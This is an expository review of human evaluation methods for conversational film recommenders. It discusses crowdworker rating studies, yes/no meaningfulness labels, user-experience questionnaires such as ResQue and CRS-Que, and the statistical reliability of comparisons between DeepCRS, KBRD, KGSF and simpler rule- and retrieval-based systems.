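A single rating doesn't show what went wrong. A reply might get 2 out of 5 because it recommended a horror film to someone who wanted a comedy, because it recommended a good comedy in half a sentence, or because it asked a sensible question when the seeker wanted a title. A developer would have to fix a different component in each case, and can't tell which from the ratings alone. Two raters who agree on every fact about a reply can also score it differently because one minds bad grammar more than the other does.

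Manzoor and colleagues analysed 1,602 ratings that crowdworkers had given to replies from KBRD and CRB-CRS to see what affects the scores. Each additional item mentioned in a reply, such as a film title, was associated with a rating about a third of a point higher on the five-point scale. Longer replies scored slightly lower, by about 0.14 points for every ten additional words. Raters who knew more about films gave slightly higher ratings.

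Naming a film has a large enough effect to matter when comparing systems. This may mean that raters liked the films, or just that any title looks more like an answer than a vague remark does. The effects of the raters' characteristics are less certain. Manzoor and colleagues write that their model allowed for differences between participants, but their results list two groups of 801 ratings, which matches the two systems, not the 89 raters. If the model grouped the data that way, it treated nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people, which can make weak effects look statistically significant.

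Judges can instead rate each aspect separately. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes CRSArena-Eval, a collection in which 109 workers rated several aspects of 467 dialogues and of the 2,235 system turns in them. This took 20,962 ratings, a lot of work for a team that only wants to know whether its new system beats the old one.

### A rating study step by step

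Manzoor and Jannach built the web application INFACT for their own meaningfulness studies, then released it so that others could run similar ones. Researchers can change the questions, the scale and the number of replies. A study in the form Manzoor and Jannach used runs as follows.

1. The researchers draw dialogue situations at random from ReDial, so that the ratings cover the opening, middle and end of conversations. They obtain a reply to each situation from every system in the comparison.
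2. A participant reads about the study and its instructions and consents to take part.
3. The participant sees a dialogue from its first message up to one of the seeker's messages. Below it are three replies, one from each system, in random order and without the systems' names. Film titles appear in quotation marks so that they stand out from the other words.
4. The participant rates each reply on a five-point scale from "entirely meaningless" to "perfectly meaningful".
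5. This happens ten times. One of the ten situations is an attention check, in which one of the replies contains an instruction to select a particular score. If the participant selects another, the researchers discard everything that person submitted.
6. The participant fills in a closing questionnaire about the dialogues and the chatbot, and answers questions about age, education, English, film-watching habits and experience with chatbots. The program then issues a code that a crowdworker can use to show that the task is finished.

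The program also records how long each step takes, which helps spot people who click through without reading. Each reliable participant yields 27 usable ratings, three for each of the nine real situations. In their 2021 study, Manzoor and Jannach paid crowdworkers $1.60 for a task that took about 11 minutes, or roughly six cents a rating. At that price, a study can involve far more people than the usual panel of three. Ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other, however, and Manzoor and Jannach warn that the statistical analysis has to check for this.

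Different kinds of attention check catch different people. Someone can follow an instruction to select "2" and then rate the remaining replies carelessly, whereas spotting a planted bad reply requires the same judgement as the task itself. In the 2021 study, participants failed if they rated a deliberately meaningless reply 4 or 5, and about half of the 137 did. In the 2023 study, participants had to select a prescribed score, and only 9 of 107 failed. The difference may also reflect recruitment, since the later study accepted only crowdworkers who were fluent in English and interested in films.

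### What the closing questionnaire measures

After the ratings, participants say how far they agree with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages for the 58 participants whom Manzoor and Jannach kept in 2021, with the statements in paraphrase:

| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogues were natural | 3.86 | 0.54 |
| The dialogue situations looked realistic | 4.05 | 0.57 |
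| Such dialogues could also happen between humans | 4.03 | 0.79 |
| Going by the best reply in each dialogue, the chatbot would be useful | 4.03 | 0.74 |
| Going by the best reply in each dialogue, I would probably use such a chatbot | 3.78 | 0.89 |

The figures are not scores for any system, so although they look encouraging, they are not evidence that the chatbots were natural and useful.

The first three statements are mostly about ReDial, because people wrote the dialogues and software produced only the replies shown beneath them. A participant who found the dialogue natural was therefore largely judging human writing, and the third statement was literally true of every dialogue situation shown.

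Manzoor and Jannach take the averages as a sign that participants noticed something artificial in the dialogues, which they attribute to the rules the crowdworkers had to follow, such as the minimum number of films. That is possible, but the participants rated no unscripted conversations for comparison, so we can't tell whether 3.86 is low. In *Yearning for Better Metrics*, Müller, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 nano a similar question about roughly 10,000 ReDial dialogues. It gave the recommenders only about 3 out of 5 for humanness, although they were all human. Müller and colleagues suggest that the model may be a poor judge or that the crowdworkers put in little effort. Either way, a middling score for naturalness doesn't show that a machine wrote the text.

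The statements on usefulness have a different problem. Because of the phrase about the best reply, participants had to imagine a chatbot that always gave whichever of the three replies they liked most. No such chatbot exists, and it would be much better than any of the three real systems. If each system gave a good reply in 60% of situations and their failures were unrelated, at least one of the three replies would be good in $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%, of situations. The true figure would be lower because some situations are hard for every system. Participants could still honestly agree that the imaginary chatbot was useful while each real one failed 40% of the time. Manzoor and Jannach acknowledge that they can't know how far each system influenced these answers.

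The name "intention to reuse" also overstates what the last item measured, since nobody in the study had used a chatbot. They had read excerpts from other people's conversations and rated possible continuations. By contrast, *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*, a 2004 paper on a restaurant recommender called the Adaptive Place Advisor, reproduces a questionnaire that asked people about their own conversations with that one system. They answered whether it talked too much or too little, how easy it was to find a restaurant they liked, and whether it recommended any. They also placed the conversation on a scale from ordinary human-computer interaction to a phone call with a person.

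INFACT's questionnaire could come closer to this if each participant saw replies from only one system and answered questions about it. Manzoor and Jannach made the questions easy to replace, but this design would need about three times as many participants for the same number of ratings.

### Limits of the design

Each rating is for a particular reply from a particular system, so the ratings don't have the questionnaire's defects. They have other limits, which come from how the screen looks.

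Participants judge a single turn and, as in the offline test, don't see the system's own earlier replies, so they can't notice if it suggests *Jumanji* at every opportunity. Because raters could miss such repetition, Manzoor and Jannach had two annotators look for it separately.

Participants also judge for a seeker they know only through what that person typed, which in ReDial was often little beyond a few titles. They can check on IMDb whether a film is a comedy, but not whether the seeker has seen it or can't stand the lead actor. ReDial's record of seekers' opinions seldom helps, because it covers only the films in the original conversation. Participants can spot a clear mismatch, such as a children's cartoon for a fan of slow science fiction, but when several films are plausible they are guessing. A high rating means that the film looks suitable to someone who took no part in the dialogue.

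The five-point scale is absolute, but judges who see three replies side by side will probably compare them. An adequate reply may look better next to two bad ones and worse next to an excellent one, so a system's average rating can depend on which other systems it appears with. Shuffling the order keeps the same system from always appearing first, but doesn't remove this effect. Manzoor and colleagues acknowledge that rating replies in parallel may introduce bias, and say they did it to collect more ratings with fewer interactions.

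The side-by-side design also has an advantage. Because the same person rates all the replies to a situation, a harsh rater is harsh to every system, and the comparison stays fair. The design is therefore better at showing which system people prefer than at showing how good any of them is. All three replies in Manzoor and Jannach's design come from systems. Adding the human recommender's reply, as Li and colleagues did in their ranking study, would help show how good the systems are, because it would show what score a competent answer gets from the same raters.

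### ResQue and CRS-Que

A longer questionnaire, answered by people who have used the system, avoids several of these problems. This is already the usual method in user experience research. In 21 of the 23 studies covered by *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), participants reported on their own experience, typically in a survey after the conversation. Many of these studies adapted established questionnaires, such as ResQue.

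Pu and colleagues developed the ResQue questionnaire, short for "Recommender systems' Quality of user experience", by collecting questions from earlier research, having experts review them, and testing the result in a large user survey. The final version has 32 questions on 15 qualities, arranged in four layers: perceptions of the system, such as whether its recommendations match the user's interests; beliefs, such as whether the system is useful; attitudes, such as trust and satisfaction; and intentions, such as returning or buying something. Each layer shapes the next.

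This structure helps a researcher look for the cause of a bad result. If people don't intend to return, their answers in the other layers may show whether the recommendations were poor or the system was tiresome to use. But Pu and colleagues designed ResQue for recommenders in general, and it includes questions about page layout and the variety of items in a list, but few about how well a system converses.

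Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted this questionnaire in *Key Qualities of Conversational Recommender Systems*. They removed the questions on layout and variety and added conversational qualities such as understanding, adaptability, rapport and humanness, which left 37 questions on 19 qualities. They tested these on 173 people who had used a music chatbot to find five favourite songs. Some of the statements express much the same idea in opposite directions. For example, one is that the chatbot cares about the user, and another is that the user feels no connection with it. Anyone who agrees with both probably isn't reading the statements. By contrast, all five of INFACT's statements are favourable to the dialogues or the chatbot, so a participant who agrees with everything produces a high score.

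Jin and colleagues then modelled which qualities were linked to an intention to use the chatbot again. The seven that were linked were accuracy, novelty, usefulness, user control, how easily people could tell the system what they liked, how well it understood them, and how well it adapted. Humanness and response quality (whether replies are readable, fluent and sensible) were not. This is a problem for evaluations that ask human judges only about fluency. However, the finding comes from a single music chatbot and from answers people gave in one sitting, which can't establish causation. If most of that chatbot's replies read well, fluency had little chance to make a difference, and it could matter a great deal in a system that produces broken sentences.

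The instrument that Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) later published as *CRS-Que* builds on the same foundation, and they tested it on recommenders for music and for mobile phones. It has a short version with one statement for each of 18 dimensions, which Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, reproduce in full:

| Layer | Dimensions | Example |
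|---|---|---|
| Perceived qualities | accuracy, novelty, interaction adequacy, explainability, adaptability, understanding, response quality, attentiveness | "The recommended items were well-chosen." |
| Beliefs | ease of use, usefulness, user control, transparency, humanness, rapport | "The chatbot cared about me." |
| Attitudes | trust and confidence, satisfaction | "I feel I could count on the chatbot" to help me choose |
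| Intentions | intention to use, intention to try the recommendations | "I will use this chatbot frequently." |

Zhang and Chen's own study shows the benefit of asking the extra questions. They had 100 people use a recommender based on ChatGPT to pick five books and five jobs. Half of them also got a ready-made opening message that told the system to ask questions one at a time and adjust to the answers. The people who got this message rated the system higher for explaining its recommendations (4.05 against 3.52), adaptability, ease of use and transparency. They gave it higher accuracy ratings for jobs but lower ones for books. A single overall rating would have combined all these differences into one. But a study that tests 18 dimensions at the usual 5% level should expect about one to show a difference by chance, so a lone significant result is weak evidence.

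CRS-Que takes longer to answer than a single rating, and it is worded for people who have used the chatbot. Researchers have begun to apply it to recorded dialogues anyway, because transcripts are much cheaper than live conversations. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers read ReDial dialogues and answer all 18 items from the seeker's point of view. This makes the problem of judging for a stranger worse, because raters must guess whether the seeker felt in control or cared for, as well as what the seeker likes. The raters agreed less about rapport than about accuracy.

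## Annotators marking each response as meaningful or not

In 2020, Jannach and Manzoor gave annotators a simpler task than rating on a scale. An annotator marked each reply that DeepCRS and KBRD produced in 70 ReDial dialogues as a meaningful way to continue or not. The share of replies marked meaningful shows how often a system works, which nobody had measured for either system.

### What a ranking and an average leave out

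Li and colleagues asked people to rank DeepCRS's replies against HRED's and the human recommender's. If HRED answered sensibly 10% of the time and DeepCRS 30%, DeepCRS would rank above HRED, but a seeker would still give up on it after a few messages. DeepCRS would also rank above HRED if the rates were 80% and 95%. Jannach and Manzoor argue that a relative comparison therefore can't show whether any of the systems is useful.

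The human recommender's reply gave that ranking a partial reference point, since a reply that ties with it for first place is probably adequate. Lower places are harder to interpret, because a judge puts a reply third whether it is gibberish or only slightly duller than two good ones.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring replies from 1 to 3, but they published only the averages. KBRD's average of 1.99 could mean that almost every reply got a 2, or that half got a 1 and half got a 3, in which case half the replies failed. The average also hides where the failures occur. Jannach and Manzoor point out that nobody can tell whether answering a goodbye with a trivial goodbye counted as a consistent reply, or how KBRD did on recommendations as opposed to small talk. Zou and colleagues later also reduced their three annotators' scores to an average for each system.

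Jannach and Manzoor had a more concrete reason to be suspicious, because many of DeepCRS's replies made no sense even in the hand-picked example conversations that Li and colleagues had published.

### The study

Jannach and Manzoor used the same 758 replies as in the copying test. They had obtained these by giving both systems the recorded dialogue up to and including each of the seeker's messages.

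The three judges were doctoral students in computer science. One was an author of the study, and the other two worked in different fields and didn't know its purpose. One of these two labelled all of DeepCRS's replies, the other labelled all of KBRD's, and the author independently labelled both sets. The judges also marked which replies were chit-chat and whether each recommendation suited the preferences the seeker had stated so far. They looked up unfamiliar films on IMDb.

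Jannach and Manzoor didn't define "meaningful" for the judges, to avoid biasing them. The judges rejected replies that ignored what the seeker had just said, repeated a question, ended the conversation abruptly, broke off halfway or recommended an unsuitable film.

Manzoor and Jannach reported the results again in 2021, in an extended version of the study. The counts are averages of the two judges for each system:

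| | DeepCRS | KBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful replies | 277 of 399 (69%) | 209 of 359 (58%) |
| Meaningful chit-chat | 112 of 132 (85%) | 77 of 88 (87%) |
| Meaningful recommendations | 63 of 106 (60%) | 66 of 119 (55%) |
| Dialogues free of problems | 5 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Dialogues with no meaningful recommendation | 25 of 70 | 20 of 70 |

Together, the two systems failed on 272 of 758 replies (36%), or about two per dialogue. The nine broken dialogues in the ReDial sample explain only part of this. Nine dialogues of average length contain about 51 DeepCRS replies, so even if all of those had failed, about 71 of DeepCRS's 122 failures would have come from other dialogues.

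The overall figures overstate the systems' quality because they include chit-chat, which is easy. Chit-chat, mostly answers to "hello", "thank you" and "goodbye", made up 39% of the replies that the judges marked as meaningful. Without it, 62% of DeepCRS's replies were meaningful, compared with 49% of KBRD's.

The recommendations were often poor in ways anyone could see. One seeker said she liked *Avengers: Infinity War*, a superhero film, and the system suggested *The Secret Life of Pets*. The judges also rejected films that the seeker had just mentioned, although Recall@K can count such repeats as correct.

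### KBRD falls behind

Chen and colleagues had reported KBRD ahead of DeepCRS on every score. The yes/no labels put it 11 points behind.

Recommendations account for little of this gap. KBRD's were 4 points worse, despite its access to DBpedia, but with only 106 and 119 recommendations to compare, a difference of up to about 13 points could easily be chance. KBRD actually had fewer dialogues with no good recommendations.

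Most of the gap comes from replies that are neither chit-chat nor recommendations, such as questions to the seeker, answers and comments. Annotators marked 102 of DeepCRS's 161 such replies as meaningful (63%), and 66 of KBRD's 152 (43%). These counts come from subtracting the other two groups from the totals, which assumes that no reply is both chit-chat and a recommendation and that a judge who rejected a recommendation also rejected the reply containing it. Recall@K doesn't measure what a system writes in these replies.

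The result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 annotators' preference for KBRD, because a system can have a better average score and still fail more often. Suppose the annotators gave KBRD a 1 for 42% of its replies, a 2 for 17% and a 3 for 41%, and gave DeepCRS a 1 for 31%, a 2 for 65% and a 3 for 4%. The averages would be 1.99 for KBRD and 1.73 for DeepCRS, the same as the published ones, and the shares of 1s would match the failure rates from the yes/no study. These distributions are hypothetical, since Chen and colleagues didn't publish the real ones.

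The ranking of the two systems is also less certain, because KBRD came out ahead again when Manzoor and Jannach had crowdworkers rate replies from both on a five-point scale. The failure rate of roughly a third is therefore better supported than the ranking.

### Checking the labels

The two judges agreed on 92.73% of DeepCRS's replies and 95.82% of KBRD's. (The 2020 paper gives 93.89% for KBRD, and the 2021 version doesn't explain the change.) These are raw percentages, and two people who answered at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

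$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Manzoor and Jannach don't report it, but it can be estimated from their figures. If both judges accepted 69.4% of DeepCRS's replies at random, they would both say yes in $0.694^2$ of cases and both say no in $0.306^2$, so

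$$p_e = 0.694^2 + 0.306^2 = 0.575, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.927 - 0.575}{1 - 0.575} = 0.83$$

For KBRD, the chance agreement is 0.513 and kappa is 0.91, or 0.87 with the older agreement figure, so chance explains little of the agreement. The estimate assumes that the two judges marked responses as meaningful equally often, which is nearly true because they rarely disagreed.

The author and one outsider judged each system's replies, with a different outsider for each system. A harsher outsider for KBRD cannot explain why DeepCRS ranked higher. The two judges disagreed on 29 of DeepCRS's replies and 15 of KBRD's. The published counts are averages of the two judges, so each judge's own count differs from the average by at most half the number of disagreements. Each judge of DeepCRS therefore accepted between 66% and 73% of its replies, and each judge of KBRD accepted between 56% and 60%. The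 author labelled both sets and so must have put DeepCRS ahead.

The same bounds ease the worry that an author who set out to criticize the systems might judge them harshly, because the outside annotators alone rejected at least 27% of DeepCRS's replies and at least 40% of KBRD's.

A more serious concern is that the judges could see the human recommender's reply next to the system's. A judge who has just read a good answer may be stricter with a different one. Manzoor and Jannach acknowledge this but consider the risk modest, especially because the judges agreed so well. That is a weak defence, because both judges saw the same human reply, and if it influenced them in the same direction, it would have raised their agreement.

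The judges also didn't label the human replies, so we don't know how often they would have marked a crowdworker's message as meaningful. The rate would surely have been below 100%, given the nine broken dialogues. Yes/no labels can measure how often a system fails without a baseline, but a failure rate of 36% would be easier to interpret next to the human one.

Other researchers have found much less agreement when they asked a similar question. For CRSArena-Eval, described in *FACE* (2025), crowdworkers judged replies from nine systems, including KBRD and one based on ChatGPT. They rated relevance, meaning whether a reply made sense and met the user's interests, from 0 to 3, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.61. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason, since the workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions and the researchers dismissed those who failed hidden tests.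 A four-point scale leaves more room to disagree than a yes/no question does. The workers also judged real conversations between people and the systems, and there were many more judges than three doctoral students. Müller and colleagues question any protocol that relies on a single annotator.

The kappa of 0.8 to 0.9 therefore shows that two similar people labelled these replies alike, but seekers might have judged differently which ones were meaningful. *FACE* still supports the broader conclusion, because none of the nine systems reached the high end of the workers' scales.

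### Failures that raters of single turns overlook

To find the repetition that raters of single turns miss, Manzoor and Jannach had two people, an author and a doctoral student from outside the field, read through a new random sample of 70 dialogues. They counted particular kinds of failure:

| | DeepCRS | KBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated recommendation | 19 | 32 |
| Repeated utterance | 4 | 14 |
| Broken reply | 0 | 17 |
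| No reply | 0 | 7 |
| Failure to respond to a question | 18 | 13 |

Manzoor and Jannach consider the number of repeats not too high, given that their crowdworkers had rated 522 dialogue situations from these dialogues. But a system can only repeat a recommendation when it makes one, so the number of recommendations is a better basis for comparison. The earlier sample of 70 dialogues contained 106 recommendations from DeepCRS and 119 from KBRD. If the new sample had similar numbers, about one in six of DeepCRS's recommendations and one in four of KBRD's were repeats.

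They take the repeats as a sign that the systems have trouble keeping track of the dialogue. The set-up probably contributed as well. If the systems received the recorded dialogue at each turn, as in the yes/no study, KBRD's input would not have included its own earlier suggestions. In a live conversation the input would include them, so the repeats might be less frequent. The set-up doesn't explain recommending a film that the seeker has just named, since her message was in the input.

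The broken replies were either unfinished or repeated the same statement several times. The missing replies all came at the end of a dialogue, where they did little harm, though some conversations stopped abruptly. KBRD's perplexity did not reflect either problem.

The two readers agreed on every repeat, broken reply and missing reply. This is unsurprising, because whether a reply is repeated or missing is a matter of fact. A short program could count most of these failures, so human reading was useful here mainly for discovering what to count. Manzoor and Jannach note that a simple rule could prevent the repeats.

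Identifying unanswered questions takes more judgement. For example, a seeker asks whether Reese Witherspoon is in the film, and the system ignores the question or replies with a generality. The table counts every case to which at least one reader objected. Both readers objected in 15 of 18 cases for DeepCRS and 11 of 13 for KBRD, but in only 9 of 15 for a simple rule-based system that Manzoor and Jannach had written for comparison. That system might answer a question about a film's plot with "I have not seen it yet", which one reader found acceptable and the other didn't.

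These counts are low partly because ReDial's seekers rarely ask such questions. The systems would probably look worse on a dataset where seekers asked more of them. DeepCRS and KBRD learned from dialogues that seldom mention who acted in a film, so they had little chance to learn the answers.

Questions remained difficult for a much stronger system. In *ChatGPT as a Conversational Recommender System*, Manzoor, Ziegler and colleagues (2024) had people rate 475 replies from an early ChatGPT model for meaningfulness on a five-point scale. Only 42 of the replies, or 9%, got a 1 or a 2. Most of these failures came when several films had already come up and the seeker asked about the latest one, for example whether it was good. The model often described a different film. A low score on a five-point scale isn't the same as a "no", so the 9% isn't directly comparable to the 36%, but the improvement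 is obvious.

Developers learn more when annotators name the errors in a response than when they only mark it as meaningful or not. In *TRACE* (2026), a study of tourism recommenders that have to support their suggestions with quotations, five annotators marked the errors they found in 90 replies from three baseline systems. They called 67% of the replies too vague, found an irrelevant quotation in 61% and the wrong place in 32%, and judged only 5.6% free of errors. One of the baselines filled in fixed templates, and annotators marked all of its replies as vague, so the 67% is weak evidence about the best current systems. Chance-corrected agreement on error types was only 0.31, as annotators often agreed that something was wrong with a reply but marked different errors.

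## Crowdworkers rating rival systems side by side

The yes/no labels came from only three doctoral students. To get more judges and a finer scale, Manzoor and Jannach ran three online experiments in which people saw three systems' replies to the same dialogue situation and rated each for meaningfulness from 1 to 5. Every experiment compared two published neural systems with a much simpler one that Manzoor and Jannach had built themselves, and the simple one always came first. These are the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets:

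| Their own system | Raters kept | Situations rated | DeepCRS | KBRD | KGSF | Own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (rbCRS) | 58 of 137 | 522 | 3.07 (1.47) | 3.52 (1.40) | – | 3.77 (1.29) |
| Simple retrieval (RB-CRS) | 60 of 87 | 540 | 3.13 (1.49) | 3.46 (1.45) | – | 3.71 (1.32) |
| Improved retrieval (CRB-CRS) | 90 of 107 | 810 | – | 3.62 (1.33) | 3.26 (1.48) | 3.78 (1.21) |

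### A few dozen if-statements

With the first experiment, Manzoor and Jannach wanted to find out how much hand-written dialogue knowledge a system needs to match the end-to-end ones. Their rule-based system, rbCRS, chooses its replies with a few dozen if-statements. Keyword rules sort the seeker's message into one of a few types, and each type has its own kind of reply:

- If the seeker says hello, thank you or goodbye, rbCRS answers in kind.
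- If she has just opened the conversation with a greeting, it usually asks what she likes.
- If she wants a recommendation, it names a film.
- If she asks what it thinks of a film, it answers with something encouraging, such as "Yes, you should try it out." To any other question, it replies that it doesn't know or hasn't seen the film.
- If she seems to have settled on a film, it encourages her.

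rbCRS picks its wording at random from a small stock of ReDial sentences. To choose a film, it looks for a genre word in the dialogue and picks a film of that genre. If it finds no genre word, it uses matrix factorization to find a film similar to the one the seeker mentioned last. This technique condenses a large table of viewers' ratings into a short list of numbers per film, so that films with similar audiences get similar numbers. rbCRS recommends only films among the 15% most popular in its ratings data, and never the same film twice in a dialogue.

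rbCRS beat KBRD by a quarter of a point (p = 0.002), mostly because it got more top ratings and fewer 1s. About 80% of its replies got a 3 or better, although it cannot answer factual questions.

Müller and colleagues found that messages in ReDial average 6.8 words and that a few films, led by *Black Panther*, account for a large share of the mentions. A program that can greet people, name a well-known film and say goodbye therefore covers much of these dialogues.

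Manzoor and Jannach built rbCRS to see how hard it is to match the neural systems, and on ReDial it was not hard. The evaluations that introduced DeepCRS, KBRD and KGSF could not have shown this, because none included a rule-based dialogue system as a baseline. Manzoor and Jannach don't claim that rules are better than learning in general. They expect rbCRS to fail in other domains and possibly on other film datasets, and they say if-statements shouldn't be the future of conversational recommenders.

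### Replies taken from recorded dialogues

DeepCRS and KBRD mostly reproduced training sentences, so the next step was a system that does so by design. *Generation-based vs. Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation* (Manzoor and Jannach, 2021) describes such a system, RB-CRS. It compares the seeker's last message with the seeker messages in the ReDial training data by looking for shared words, giving rare words more weight. It takes the five closest matches and collects the replies that human recommenders gave to them, keeping only replies of 2 to 12 words. If at least two of the five candidates mention a film, it returns the shortest of these, replacing the original title with a more suitable one. Otherwise, it picks from the replies that mention no film and returns the one whose seeker message was the closest match.

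This was enough to beat KBRD by 0.25 points, the same margin as the rule-based system's. RB-CRS had trouble with very short messages, though, because there are few words to match in a "yes" or an "ok". Manzoor and Jannach therefore built CRB-CRS, which takes more of the dialogue into account:

1. It searches four times, using the last seeker message alone, then that message with the recommender's previous one, then with the previous exchange, and finally the whole dialogue. Each search returns up to five replies of 3 to 20 words.
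2. Within each set, a small language model called DistilBERT measures how similar the replies are to each other. CRB-CRS keeps only the most similar pairs. If most of the candidates recommend a film and one says "you're welcome", the odd one out tends to disappear.
3. It ranks the remaining replies by how common their word pairs are in the messages of human recommenders.
4. It fills in a film, using similarity to the last film mentioned or the requested genre, and corrects the genre words and actors' names around it. If the seeker seems to want a description of a film, it can insert a plot summary.

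The score in the third step is

$$F(r) = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i}\log\frac{B(w_i,w_{i+1})}{U(w_i)+V}$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of word pairs in the reply $r$, $B$ counts how often a pair occurs in the human recommenders' messages, $U$ counts how often the pair's first word occurs, and $V$ is the number of different words. A higher score means a more ordinary-sounding reply. Manzoor and Jannach found that the scores lie between −5 and −1. They then add 5 points to any reply with a recommendation if the seeker has just named a film, and 2 points to a chit-chat reply if the seeker has just made chit-chat.

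No two scores differ by more than about 4, so the bonus of 5 always outweighs the difference and in effect acts as another hand-written rule. Because CRB-CRS mixes retrieval with such rules, its success isn't clear evidence that retrieving sentences works better than generating them. The evidence on fluency alone is a little clearer. In *Towards Conversational Recommendation over Multi-Type Dialogs* (2020), by a separate group, three people judged a retrieval model to be more fluent than a generation model. The researchers attributed this to people having written the retrieval model's replies.

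### When the seeker asks a question

In all three experiments, crowdworkers gave each reply a single overall rating, which can hide how poorly a system answers questions about films. In the experiment with RB-CRS, Manzoor and Jannach found 25 situations that ended with the seeker asking for an explanation or for a fact, such as whether an actor appears in a film. DeepCRS handled these best, but even its replies got very low ratings in more than two thirds of the cases. When one seeker asked what *You Don't Mess with the Zohan* was about, a system wrongly replied that it was about "a group of friends who find their lives in the world of the", breaking off mid-sentence.

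RB-CRS did poorly too, but it often got a 3 when it ignored the question and recommended a film. KBRD mostly gave an unsuitable reply without a recommendation.

The pattern was stronger in the third experiment, where 34 such situations received 96 sets of ratings. CRB-CRS averaged 3.94, KBRD 3.29 and KGSF 2.76. CRB-CRS did at least as well on questions as overall (3.78). Manzoor and Jannach suggest that CRB-CRS's film data may have helped, but they also noticed that raters were lenient when a system answered a question with a recommendation. The neural systems more often gave evasive replies, such as "I haven't seen that one yet".

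If a seeker asks who stars in a film, naming another film doesn't answer the question. Part of CRB-CRS's lead may therefore come from naming films when the seeker wanted something else. The raters may also have read quickly and missed the problem, because a reply that names a film looks normal in a dialogue about films.

Raters could be too harsh as well. Manzoor and Jannach looked at 32 situations in which all three replies got a 1 or a 2, and judged the low ratings at least partly subjective in 12 of them. Eleven of the 32 ended with a remark that made no particular request, such as "Yeah, he was Salieri", so the system had to move the conversation along by itself.

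### How firm the differences are

CRB-CRS led KBRD by 0.16 points, and the ratings of each system have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the lead is about an eighth of the typical spread. Manzoor and Jannach report it as significant at the 5% level under Tukey's test, which allows for the fact that three systems make three comparisons. The published figures are enough to check how close the call was. With 810 ratings per system and a pooled standard deviation of 1.34, the smallest gap that passes the test is

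$$3.31 \times \frac{1.34}{\sqrt{810}} \approx 0.156$$

where 3.31 is the test's critical value for three groups. The lead only just passes, and only if all 810 ratings are independent. They came from 90 people who rated nine situations each.

Raters who are harsh to every system don't affect the comparison, but raters who consistently favour one system's style make it less reliable. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's preferences in different situations, the variance of the average gap grows by a factor of $1 + 8\rho$. Even a $\rho$ of 0.05 raises the variance by 40% and the smallest significant gap to about 0.185. However, the same person probably gives similar ratings to two replies to the same situation, which makes the comparison more precise than the test assumes. An analysis of the paired differences would account for both effects. Without one, it is safest to treat CRB-CRS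 and KBRD as about equal.

The other gaps are more robust. KBRD's lead of 0.36 over KGSF would remain significant even with a $\rho$ of 0.5. The rule-based system's lead of 0.25 over KBRD is less robust than that. Its reported p-value of 0.002 is close to what a plain t-test on 522 independent ratings gives, and it would rise to about 0.01 with a $\rho$ of 0.05.

The first experiment has a different weakness, its raters. Of the 137 recruits, 68 (50%) failed the attention check by giving a planted nonsense reply a 4 or a 5. Someone clicking at random would fail only 40% of the time, so the group did worse than chance. Many of the careless raters probably gave high ratings out of habit.

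A single check can't catch every careless rater. If careless raters pick a 4 or a 5, and so fail, three times out of four, the 68 failures imply about 91 careless raters, of whom 23 would have passed. Manzoor and Jannach removed another 11 people by hand, such as those who gave completely different scores to "Hi" and "Hi there". On these assumptions, perhaps a dozen of the remaining 58 were careless. Eighteen of the 58 were personal contacts of the researchers, though they couldn't see which system had written which reply.

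Careless raters are unlikely to have produced the ranking. The replies appeared in random order without system names, so careless clicking adds noise without favouring any system and makes the gaps between systems look smaller than they are. The absolute averages are less trustworthy, because raters who habitually click 4 raise all of them.

A bias towards the researchers' own system is harder to exclude. Manzoor and Jannach designed all three winners, and the DeepCRS, KBRD and KGSF developers had likewise each reported a win for their own system. As precautions, Manzoor and Jannach wrote CRB-CRS's rules for film data while looking at 70 dialogues that were not in the test, and they put the code and study material online.

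### KGSF falls below KBRD

KGSF came last in the third experiment, which surprised Manzoor and Jannach and contradicts the paper that introduced KGSF. (In a 2022 summary of their work, *Revisiting Retrieval-based Approaches for Conversational Recommender Systems*, they write that KGSF outperformed KBRD. This is probably a slip, because their original paper reports and discusses the opposite figures.) The gap is too large for chance to be a good explanation, which leaves four others.

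Weak metrics are one explanation for the gap between KGSF's automatic scores and its crowdworker ratings. KGSF had beaten KBRD on Recall@10 and on every version of Distinct-n, with 0.52 against 0.42 on Distinct-4, but neither metric depends on whether the reply fits the conversation. The ranked list and the reply can also be only loosely connected. In a dialogue that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, the seeker wants a fantasy film and the recommender component picks *Pan's Labyrinth*, but the component that writes the reply adds *Stardust*, which the recommender had not picked. The crowdworkers rated the replies, so a better list would have helped KGSF only to the extent that it changed them.

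This can't be the whole story, because Zhou and colleagues' three human annotators preferred KGSF too, for both fluency and informativeness.

However, the annotators were answering a different question. In a later experiment that used the same meaningfulness scale, Manzoor and colleagues also had participants rate each reply on narrower qualities. They then estimated how much each quality contributed to meaningfulness in the 720 replies that contained a recommendation. One more point for information adequacy, which includes understanding what the seeker wants, went with 0.37 more points for meaningfulness, compared with 0.36 for recommendation accuracy and only 0.10 for language quality. A system could therefore become much more fluent and barely improve its meaningfulness rating. The estimates come from two other systems, and we can infer less from them about informativeness, which overlaps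 with information adequacy. KGSF's lead on informativeness should have raised its crowd ratings somewhat.

Three judges can easily share a quirk, but *C2-CRS* (2022), which presents a newer system, reports a separate human evaluation in which KGSF was also rated the most informative of the older systems. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication, but it makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke of three particular annotators.

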